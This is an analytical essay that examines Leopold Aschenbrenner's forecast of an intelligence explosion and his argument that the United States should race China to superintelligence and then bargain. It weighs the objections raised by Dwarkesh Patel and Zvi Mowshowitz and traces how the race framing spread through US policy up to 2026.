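The explosion would then spread beyond AI research. Aschenbrenner regarded robotics mainly as a software problem, which the automated researchers could solve. Factory workers might follow instructions from AI through glasses and earphones until robots replaced them. Robot factories could then build more robot factories without running short of labour, and the economy might grow by 30% a year or more. He thought a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade, which would create the military advantage he expected. He was much less sure of this stage and told Patel that he had "a lot of uncertainty"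 about the 2030s.

### Patel's objections

Patel accepted that superintelligence was possible but doubted it could follow AGI within a year. Progress had not kept pace with the hundredfold growth in researchers over the past century, and if returns diminish steeply enough, millions more will add little. He asked why OpenAI didn't hire the hundreds of thousands of people with an IQ of 150 and train them.

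Aschenbrenner said that a laboratory could train one AI system and copy it, whereas people take years to train and a laboratory that hired 100,000 of them would get no research done. He agreed that ideas become harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research than the last, but he still thought explosive progress was likely. He estimated that algorithms had improved 100-fold in four years while the relevant staff at a leading laboratory had grown about tenfold. If a 100-fold improvement also makes automated research 100 times more productive, and the next such improvement needs only ten times the effort, progress can sustain itself. Even if it couldn't, he expected the sudden increase in automated researchers to produce a large burst of progress.

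The 100-fold figure comes from data, but the tenfold figure was his rough guess. The researchers also had far more computing power at the end of those four years than at the beginning, which probably accounts for some of the progress. If so, extra researchers alone would achieve less than he calculated.

Patel next asked how anyone would manage a million AI researchers, when people still run most companies badly after thousands of years of working in groups. Aschenbrenner answered that copies of one system could share what they learned directly and would have no office politics. He also expected that a hundred copies of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most accomplished researchers, would soon find a way to build smarter systems, so nobody would need to organize millions. No such organization had ever been run, so he had no data to support this.

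Patel also thought it might take decades to make millions of AI researchers productive, just as factories took decades to replace central steam engines with separate electric motors. Aschenbrenner agreed that such delays would slow the wider economy, but said AI research could speed up first because it happens entirely on computers. The distinction is reasonable, though AI research also needs chips and power plants, as his own cluster series shows.

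Patel added that someone shown GPT-4 ten years earlier would have expected it to automate half of all jobs. It hadn't, he argued, so an AI that seemed able to do all of a researcher's work might also have hidden gaps. Aschenbrenner largely agreed and allowed a year or two to fix them. He based that estimate on the recent pace of progress, so it would be too short if progress slowed.

The comparison with the moon landing challenged the whole method, because nobody could have predicted the date of the landing even from a count of "effective jet fuel" that adjusted for better engines. Aschenbrenner replied that in AI the relationship between inputs and results has been measured, and had held over about 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Patel pointed out that this relationship concerns predicting the next token, while the forecast depends on a new kind of training to get past the data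 wall. Aschenbrenner said that benchmark scores also improve predictably with scale, but conceded that unhobbling was "slightly separate". His data therefore give stronger support to the claim that models would keep improving than to his date for a model that could do a researcher's job.

Patel mentioned the scarcity of computing power for experiments only briefly, but Aschenbrenner considered it probably the most important bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and 100 million automated researchers would have no more chips for this than human researchers would. *Situational Awareness* argues that the automated researchers could still get ten times as much from each chip by running small experiments and extrapolating, checking every line of code before starting, and learning to predict which ideas would fail. Colleagues at AI laboratories told Aschenbrenner that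 avoiding mistakes and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Their estimate is an informed opinion about projects run by humans.

Aschenbrenner said that perhaps the most compelling counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the important advances in algorithms. Bradbury thought this was because academics lack computing power. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips achieves little. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on other problems and didn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He also cited a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without pulling ahead. Both explanations fit the academics' record,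 so we can't infer from it whether a tenfold speed-up is possible.

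## The argument that the United States must lead and then bargain

If AI research does speed up tenfold, a country that starts a year or two ahead could end up decades ahead in technology. Aschenbrenner concluded from this that the United States and its allies should gain a clear lead in superintelligence and only then offer China a deal.

### From a two-year lead to military dominance

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the state that controls it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or disarm its rivals with acceptable losses. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, which he described in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the *Situational Awareness* essay on China. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people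 and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Both loss ratios roughly fit the 100:1 kill ratio he quoted to Patel. He attributed the coalition's success to guided weapons, stealth and better sensors, which gave it a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of progress into less than a decade, and at that pace a state two or three years ahead would have at least as large an advantage.

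Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading state could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. The Gulf War doesn't support this part of the argument. An attacker that destroyed 99% of several hundred warheads could still lose several cities to the rest, so it would need near-perfect success on the first attempt, with weapons nobody had used in war.

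His confidence also depends on the length of the lead. He told Patel he was "pretty confident" about a two-year lead, which would leave time to build the robots. He wrote only that a lead of months could plausibly give a decisive advantage, perhaps through superhuman hacking or new biological weapons. As a precedent for a quick victory, he cited the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec Empire with a modest technological advantage, some disease and a lot of cunning.

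A state with the best AI would still have to use it to build drones and missiles. Aschenbrenner said China builds about 200 times as many ships as the United States, and he worried that China would let robot factories multiply freely while the United States restricted its own. If so, the American lead could shrink just as the country tried to turn it into military power.

Aschenbrenner cares who wins the race because he thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. A ruler with obedient robot soldiers, constant surveillance and reliable lie detection would have little to fear from a coup or an uprising. He wrote that he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and democracies can correct their mistakes. He also wrote that he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party intended.

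### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner considered a close race the most dangerous case, even if America won it. During an intelligence explosion, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they could control their systems, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A two-year lead would give them time to do this, but with a two-month lead they would probably carry on for fear that China would overtake them. New weapons might also upset the balance of deterrence every few weeks. He wanted the United States to have a lead like the one it held in the Second World War, when the German atomic bomb project was years behind.

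The Manhattan Project shows that a government with a lead may not use it to slow down and be careful. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans still tested their first bomb that July, although they were also at war with Japan. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on leaders who will give up some of their advantage after years of hearing that the country must win.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, questioned how much the extra months would achieve. If alignment turns out to be easy, nobody needs them. If it is so hard that developers get only one chance, a few more months of work won't be enough. The extra months therefore help only if alignment is moderately hard, and only if work at the end is worth much more than work done earlier. Aschenbrenner expects that kind of problem, so his plan is consistent, but it depends as much on his optimism about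 alignment as on his fear of China. Mowshowitz also saw little evidence for assuming that China would be more reckless than the United States.

### Why he expects a treaty to fail

The obvious alternative to a race is an agreement to slow down. In his essay, Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because the parties would be too tempted by breakout, a sudden dash by one of them to gain a lead before the others can respond.

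Aschenbrenner compared an AI treaty to nuclear arms control in his interview with Patel. If the two superpowers cut their arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 and one cheats by building 10,000 more, little changes, because each can still destroy the other. A rogue state that builds its first bomb doesn't threaten the balance either. But if the treaty had abolished nuclear weapons, a single secret bomb would give its owner enormous power. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would be more like abolition, since the first state to run an intelligence explosion might gain an advantage the others could never overcome. He also cited Germany's rapid buildup of a modern air force in the 1930s, when its neighbours barely had one.

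Whether such a treaty can hold depends on whether the other parties can notice and stop a cheater before it wins. If a three-month lead is decisive, they have less than three months. If a decisive lead takes two years, the case Aschenbrenner is confident about, they have much longer, though the cheater might become too strong to stop well before then. His argument against treaties therefore relies on a short lead being decisive, which he is less sure of.

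Patel had once debated a similar question with Richard Rhodes, the historian of the atomic bomb. Rhodes thought a world without nuclear weapons could be stable, because a country that cheated would need about six months to build one, and other countries could invade in that time. Patel disagreed about nuclear weapons but thought the argument might work better for AI. Data centres stay in one place, where satellites can see them and cruise missiles can hit them, and their electricity use reveals them.

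Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability would make the period even more volatile. He did not explain why inspectors would miss the cheating. A better answer would have been the point he made earlier in the interview, when discussing the Gulf, that it is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or running one. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but a government could break out by switching its existing data centres from serving customers to AI research. Satellites also cannot detect better algorithms, which supply about half the progress in his forecast. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips.

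Later proposals were more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification to catch cheating. Another scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would use the vulnerability of data centres to attack, including the kind of cruise missile strike that worried Aschenbrenner, as a deterrent. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz summarized the argument that states that can detect and deter one another's attempts at superintelligence might be able to delay it until the world is ready.

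Patel had also asked why Americans should begin from hostility, when humanity's distant descendants would barely remember either country. He wondered whether Chinese researchers, many of whom had studied in the West or had colleagues there, could be persuaded of the danger. Aschenbrenner doubted that the researchers would be in charge. He expected those on both sides to lose their influence to generals and politicians, as the Manhattan Project's scientists had.

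Mowshowitz accepted that a treaty would be hard but thought it "completely and utterly crazy" not to try very hard for one if the stakes were as high as Aschenbrenner believed. He suspected that America's unwillingness was a bigger obstacle than China's. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against a pact that two close rivals sign just before superintelligence, and much weaker against talks that begin years earlier, when neither side is close enough to win by cheating and both have time to develop inspections.

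### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China, but only after the race is effectively decided. The United States would first protect its secrets and build the 100 GW cluster at home. Once both governments could see that the democracies would win, the United States would offer not to attack China or interfere in its affairs, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China could keep an agreed ratio of computing power, which AI systems on both sides would help to enforce. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China would also get its "slice of the galaxy", which he meant literally.

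Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal because it would know it was losing and fear what came next. The risk of a desperate attack would give America a reason to offer generous terms.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposed that other countries join in two tiers. An inner group of democracies would build superintelligence together. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would contribute their industry. His model for this group was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would receive civilian benefits in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects. He based this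 tier on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The idea of a democratic bloc still has supporters. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argued that AI infrastructure would shape the global balance of power and that democracies had a short time to pull ahead. They estimated that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US economic output.

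The hardest part of the plan is making America's promise believable. A country strong enough to force China to negotiate would also be strong enough to break its word later. When Patel raised the problem of credibility, Aschenbrenner answered that AI would help enforce a deal. But China would have to trust that AI too. One discouraging precedent is that Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, three years after the Quebec Agreement.

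The United States also tried to bargain from a clear nuclear lead in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Its Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections in place before America gave up its own weapons. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The arms control of the 1980s, which Aschenbrenner admires, came when the two sides were roughly equal. He could reply that the American monopoly was never decisive because the Soviets could expect to catch up within a few years, whereas a lead in superintelligence might keep growing. Even so, the Soviet refusal shows that a weaker state may try to catch up rather than accept terms.

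Mowshowitz thought China would find the offer humiliating because it would confirm America's dominance, but he would still want the United States to make the offer if it reached that position. The research organization Forethought has suggested a partial remedy. It said the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, so it favoured a coalition of democracies under explicitly temporary arrangements, with large benefits and credible reassurance for the countries outside it.

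### Sabotage, Taiwan and nuclear threats

The plan requires China to see that it is losing, but China might then attack before the American lead becomes decisive. Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan, which makes the chips America needs, or blow up a data centre in Arizona.

Aschenbrenner largely conceded the point. Right after an intelligence explosion, the leader would have superintelligence running in its data centres but not yet the robots or missile defences to protect them. A rival would have "an enormous incentive" to strike. He said the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, much as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done for West Berlin. He called this a terrible option but saw no other. He also acknowledged that China might find ways to attack without revealing who was responsible, which would make retaliation harder to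 threaten.

The threat has another weakness. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides have something to lose by fighting, but on Aschenbrenner's account China would soon lose its own nuclear deterrent even if it didn't fight. An American threat would restrain China less as it became more certain of that loss. A deal would therefore have to come late enough for the American lead to be clear but early enough to prevent an attack, and he did not explain how to recognize that moment.

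He pointed out that the late 2020s were already a dangerous period for Taiwan, because the American navy would be near a low point in its capacity while China wanted to be ready to invade. He compared the situation to a Cold War in which all the world's uranium lay in Berlin. China might not gain working chip factories by invading, since someone could disable the machines remotely, but it could still cut off America's supply of chips. Mowshowitz thought this emphasis on chips overlooked the nationalist reasons China already has for wanting the island.

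### Prediction and advice

When Patel challenged his hostility towards China, Aschenbrenner said most of the series was descriptive. That is only partly true. He predicts several outcomes he dislikes, but he also gives advice.

| Subject | What he predicts | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | A treaty between close rivals would collapse | Offer China terms once the lead is clear |
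| Secrets | The laboratories will probably fail to protect them | Lock down the laboratories now |
| China | It will try to steal American work and build more clusters | Prepare to sabotage its project |
| Data centres | Only nuclear threats will protect them | Build them in America or allied democracies |

Aschenbrenner also recommended preparing sabotage, telling Patel that the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", a reference to the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If China learned of such plans, it would have more reason to race and to distrust the later US offer to bargain.

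Predictions can also change what governments do. A Chinese official who reads that America expects every treaty to fail has less reason to propose one. Aschenbrenner feared waking China up to AGI, and Patel pointed out that people there would hear the interview and read the essays. Aschenbrenner called speaking publicly "a tough trade-off". He had held back a year earlier, partly because the subject was less public, but by 2024 he thought the secret was out and that the United States could not prepare without broad support from both parties. He hoped more people would read him in the West than in China. His reasoning makes sense if China was going to race anyway, but if China was undecided, he was taking a larger risk than he allowed for.

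### Clusters in the Gulf

Aschenbrenner's most specific advice was about the Persian Gulf, where American companies were seeking money and sites for data centres. "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" he asked Patel. He argued that a government with physical access to a cluster could seize the chips or more easily steal the model weights, which it might then pass to China.

In Aschenbrenner's example, a quarter of the computing power was in the Gulf. If the host governments seized it, America would have three times as much as they did. Patel asked why the ratio mattered if what counts is having enough automated researchers to start an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner answered that if America had 100 million automated researchers, the other side would have about 33 million, which might be enough to design terrible biological weapons. The host would also need stolen model weights,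 since he didn't think the UAE could compete on its own.

If a 3:1 ratio is too close with a Gulf monarchy, Aschenbrenner would have to insist on a much more lopsided ratio with China, which would make his offer harder for China to accept.

Even without a seizure, he thought the clusters would give dictators leverage and a "seat at the AGI table". He saw no need for Gulf money, because Microsoft alone could borrow hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave more weight to the argument that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to China, and proposed offering them the benefits of the outer tier, such as AI products and last-generation models. Mowshowitz doubted that China would want to build there, since data centres in the UAE would be no more secure for China than for America, and China could put its chips at home.

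The United States took the opposite course. In May 2025 Donald Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. He rescinded the Biden administration's detailed export controls on AI chips on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The Saudis pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in America and were allowed to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus, the largest outside the United States, with a first phase of 1 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described the campus as part of a new partnership between the two governments, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium of American partners.

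Supporters of building AI clusters in the Gulf saw it as a way to build faster. A primer from the Middle East Institute (2026) called the region's appetite for scale and speed "an external accelerator" for Washington. That fits Aschenbrenner's wish to outbuild China, but he wanted the clusters in places where the host country could not seize them.

By September 2026 the plans had grown. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, was going ahead with more than 6 GW and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Together with the Abu Dhabi campus, that would make about 11 GW, or a quarter of the total if American companies had 33 GW elsewhere. Much less capacity was close to running. In late October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, in EconoTimes, still listed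 the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, 4% of the planned campus, as expected during 2026.

So far the Gulf states have depended on American technology more than America has depended on them. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Hancock (2026) described their plans as a huge bet on Nvidia that turmoil at the company could upset. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) thought the same turmoil and uncertain American policy might instead give the region's own technology companies an edge. Either way, Washington's control over chips gives it some protection against the leverage Aschenbrenner feared, at least while the Gulf states need new chips.

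The first serious threat to the Abu Dhabi campus came from Iran, which named it as a target during the 2026 war. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans as a result (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It intended to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, as Stan reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Iran's threat supports Aschenbrenner's warning that data centres would become military targets, though it arose in an ordinary regional war that did not involve superintelligence. The UAE's new plan also weakens Patel's case for monitoring, because many small, protected sites are harder to find and destroy than one enormous campus.

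## How the race framing spread, and how much the interview had to do with it

American officials did not follow Aschenbrenner's advice on the Gulf, but by 2025 they were describing AI as a race against China much as he had. Admirers credit him for this and critics blame him, but people in Washington had talked about an AI race for years before he published anything on it, so he can be responsible only for what he added.

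### Race language before June 2024

In 2018, six years before the interview, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes countries less willing to cooperate. They also warned that a real race could lead developers to neglect safety, and that the winner might end up with too much power. In a 2013 paper, the safety researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between teams that could each go faster by taking less care. They found that the danger could increase when the teams knew more about one another's progress. Shulman later became director of research at Aschenbrenner's investment firm, according to a 2025 Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner.

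Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its March 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. It asked for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and for the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

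The Biden administration soon decided that a two-generation lead was not enough. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it wrote that successive administrations and Congress had come to see emerging technologies as central to the rivalry. The commission had held a hearing on the subject in February 2024, four months before the interview. A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testified there about Chinese investment in AI and the institutions behind it.

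Most of these officials were thinking about chips, weapons and industrial leadership. Few saw AGI as the end of a race, or expected the first country to build it to dominate the others. That idea was familiar mainly in the AI laboratories and among people who worried about AI safety. Sam Altman, for example, had been telling intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" since 2017.

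The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predated the interview. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, aimed at understanding and controlling the technology. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote that a few conversations with friends at OpenAI had persuaded them in 2020 to work on AI and national security. They wrote that people in Silicon Valley had long discussed a national project to build superintelligence, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published his essays.

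### Three kinds of evidence

The best evidence of influence is testimony from people who say Aschenbrenner changed what they thought or did. A citation is weaker evidence. It shows that a writer knew his work, but the writer might have held the same view without it. Resemblance is weaker still, because two people can take the same idea from a third. That is a serious problem here, since a specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had written up "common wisdom" from inside the leading laboratories, which anyone else who talked to people there could also have heard.

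| Date | Event | Link to Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Axios and the Observer cover the essays | Cites him |
| July 2024 | Altman's article in the Washington Post | Resemblance |
| August 2024 | Lawfare examines the forecast | Cites him |
| September 2024 | Ivanka Trump shares the essays | Cites him |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei proposes an "entente" | Resemblance |
| November 2024 | Commission calls for an AGI project | Resemblance |
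| April 2025 | Gladstone AI's report | Cites him |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan | Resemblance |
| September 2026 | Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | Resemblance, in one word |

The citations come from journalists, analysts and a member of the president's family. The three official actions in the table, by the Commission and the White House, resemble his ideas, but nothing else connects them to him.

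### The press and the first readers

Audience figures cannot show how much the interview helped spread the race framing. They count plays but don't identify which listeners write policy, and a few policymakers could matter more than a million other listeners. Writing by journalists and analysts is more useful because it shows which of the two works they were using.

Axios drew all ten of its "takeaways" from Aschenbrenner's essays and did not mention the interview. It also warned readers that most experts disagreed with him. Scott Rosenberg, its managing editor for technology, said the wider consensus was that today's language models would not inevitably develop into AGI. On 15 June the Observer published a column by John Naughton under a headline about making AI America's next Manhattan Project. Nine days later the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten reported that a 22-year-old had set Silicon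 Valley on fire, in an article that was also about the essays.

Reporters used the interview to cover Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI rather than the race to AGI. He had described the dismissal to Patel at length, so NDTV, Business Insider and others quoted the conversation. Sixteen months later, Fortune took his argument about China from the essays and used the podcast for his memories of FTX, his account of the dismissal and his remark that an investor could make a hundred times their money.

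Specialists also responded mainly to the essays rather than the interview. Kannegieter, writing for lawyers and security officials in Lawfare in August 2024, tested the essays' assumptions one by one. Mowshowitz was an exception and wrote a long, separate response to the podcast, but most of his readers already followed AI closely.

By his own account, Patel is the clearest case of someone Aschenbrenner influenced on this subject. He had a large audience and went on to discuss geopolitics with other guests. But the two had been talking for years, so even in his case the interview was only part of the influence.

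### From Altman to Ivanka Trump

On 25 July 2024 Altman published an article in the Washington Post about who would control the future of AI. He wrote that either America and its allies would lead or authoritarian governments would use AI to extend their power, and that there was no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, much more infrastructure, clear rules on exports and new international institutions. All of this overlaps with *Situational Awareness*. But Altman was already using China to argue for public money seven years earlier, and he had little reason to borrow from an employee his company had just dismissed.

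OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the argument. That autumn its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the country faced a "compute gap", an echo of the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that American politicians had wrongly feared in the late 1950s. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has described how the companies use the race to ask for unconditional help building data centres. By this logic, anyone who wants to restrain them endangers national security. The companies could have made this case without Aschenbrenner, but a former employee who seemed to have given something up to warn the public was more persuasive than a lobbyist.

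The essays probably didn't give Donald Trump the idea of racing China on AI either. His conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul appeared in June 2024, only about nine days after *Situational Awareness*. In it, he called AI dangerous but said it was going to happen anyway, so "we have to take the lead over China". Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, thought this was probably Trump's deepest discussion of AI before the election.

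The closest known link between Aschenbrenner and the Trump family is Ivanka Trump, who shared his essays on X on 25 September 2024 and recommended them. By then, according to *Panda vs. Eagle* in the newsletter Inside the Machine, the essays had taken people who work on AI policy "by storm". The piece opposes a race with China and was written to rebut Aschenbrenner, so there was no reason to flatter him.

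Her post is good evidence that the essays reached people close to a future president. She held no position in the campaign or in the administration that followed, and neither she nor her father has described a conversation about the essays. The post could still have had a large effect, because Republicans with little interest in AI might have read the essays on her recommendation.

### Amodei's entente

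In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI could do. In it he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips away from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

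This is the closest match to Aschenbrenner's plan, and it includes the same precedent. Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, had worked with Aschenbrenner at the Future Fund, and Fortune reported in 2025 that she and Aschenbrenner were engaged. Amodei may well have read the essays or heard about them first-hand.

Amodei could equally have influenced Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner cited Amodei in support of his own forecast, and both belonged to a small group of people who had discussed such plans for years. The similarity therefore makes a shared origin very likely, but we can't tell from it who had the idea first. Amodei presented his strategy as a guess, in one section of an essay that is mostly about medicine, poverty and economic growth.

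### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, released on 19 November 2024, was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. All twelve members of the commission, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

Specifically, the Commission recommended that Congress authorize and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give supplies for AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that requires manufacturers to fill important government orders before others. Despite the name, the Commission proposed money and priority for private companies rather than a secret laboratory run by a general.

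The proposal sounds like Aschenbrenner, and the timing fits, since the report was current to 11 October, four months after he published and two weeks after Ivanka Trump's post. But Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues himself. He said they should assume China might surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. He pointed to the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project, and described both as contracts with industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview.

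Kuiken's account does not rule out that Aschenbrenner influenced the proposal. People often forget where they came across an idea, and someone drafting a proposal on AGI in the summer of 2024 would have had trouble avoiding his essays. But given Kuiken's account, the evidence does not establish the usual story that a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project because Aschenbrenner had called for one. He may have made the proposal sound less strange to the other eleven commissioners, though that kind of influence would leave no record.

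The Commission also did little to argue for its main proposal. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the sections that recommend racing for it. It also pointed out that the Commission had defined AGI both as AI that equals people and as AI that surpasses the best of them at everything. The commissioners seem to have added AGI late to a report on more familiar subjects such as chips, batteries and biotechnology. That would be consistent with the idea of a race to AGI having suddenly become fashionable, whether or not Aschenbrenner made it so.

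### The hawks' own case

Kuiken made the main argument at a hearing on the report, saying that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that history shows countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). As Obsolete noted, the Commission's report contains no evidence that China was racing, though this doesn't settle what China's aims are.

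The argument can hold without it. Kuiken was asking what a careful government should do when it cannot see what its rival is doing. If America races and China turns out not to be interested, America has spent too much money, but if America waits and China turns out to be close, the loss may be permanent. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair in 2025, reasoned the same way when Axios asked whether he wanted more regulation. He said the administration's light approach did not trouble him and that he would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

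Vice President JD Vance applied this reasoning to a pause. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the government could stop AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Aschenbrenner raises the same objection to a treaty between close rivals.

The weak point of the insurance argument is its assumption that the only downside of racing is the money spent. If an American race leads China to start one, or if haste makes a loss of control more likely, racing could cause the disaster it was meant to insure against. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control, he answered that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" which the country would have to discuss. His answer doesn't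 address whether anyone can control AGI.

Some hawks took that problem more seriously. Beall (2025), who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, told a House committee in June 2025 that any nation that developed superintelligence in current conditions could cause "an existential crisis". He still thought America should lead, and he asked Congress to protect American technology and prepare for the dangers as well as promote the industry.

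### The AI Action Plan and after

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

The Action Plan, like Aschenbrenner, treats AI as a race, but it defines winning differently. For Aschenbrenner, the winner is the first state to build superintelligence. In the Action Plan, it is the country with the largest AI industry, because other countries will then use its products and follow its standards. A government with that aim wants to export American chips and models as widely as it safely can, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the most important technology inside a small group of democracies.

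The people behind the plan also had other sources. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was a technology investor and a host of the *All-In* podcast, and the administration launched the plan at a live podcast event (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*). A day later, Fortune (2025) traced the plan's outlook to a 2023 blog post by the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen and others who call themselves accelerationists want to develop and release AI as fast as possible, partly to stay ahead of China, and consider most safety rules harmful. If a podcast helped shape American AI policy in 2025, it is much more likely to have been *All-In* than the interview with Aschenbrenner.

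Politicians in both parties continued to make comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for a similar effort in a speech that Foreign Policy reported. In late 2025 the White House made the same comparison for its Genesis Mission, which commits government departments to making energy and computing power available for AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Why America must lead on artificial intelligence* (2025). By then the comparison was too common to attribute to any one author.

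The framing lost some of its force in 2026. In February, Trump gave a 108-minute State of the Union address without discussing the technology race with China, an omission that Semafor's *Trump's State of the Union address largely skips AI* found surprising. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later reported that officials had become more worried about what hackers could do with new models, and that the public had little interest in a pitch amounting to "get rich and beat China".

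On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November, in *What's In A Name?*, that the term is the administration's new name for AI and leaves the legal definition unchanged. It would therefore cover a tool that sorts tax forms, which is not superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense, so the order is weak evidence of his influence.

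### Testimony about his influence in Washington

Fortune published the fullest account of Aschenbrenner's influence in October 2025. It reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed the essays around, and that he was holding private discussions with some of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with him at OpenAI, recalled thinking that "some general or national security person" would read the essays and decide to act. A former OpenAI researcher said that even if the details were wrong, "the timing was perfect."

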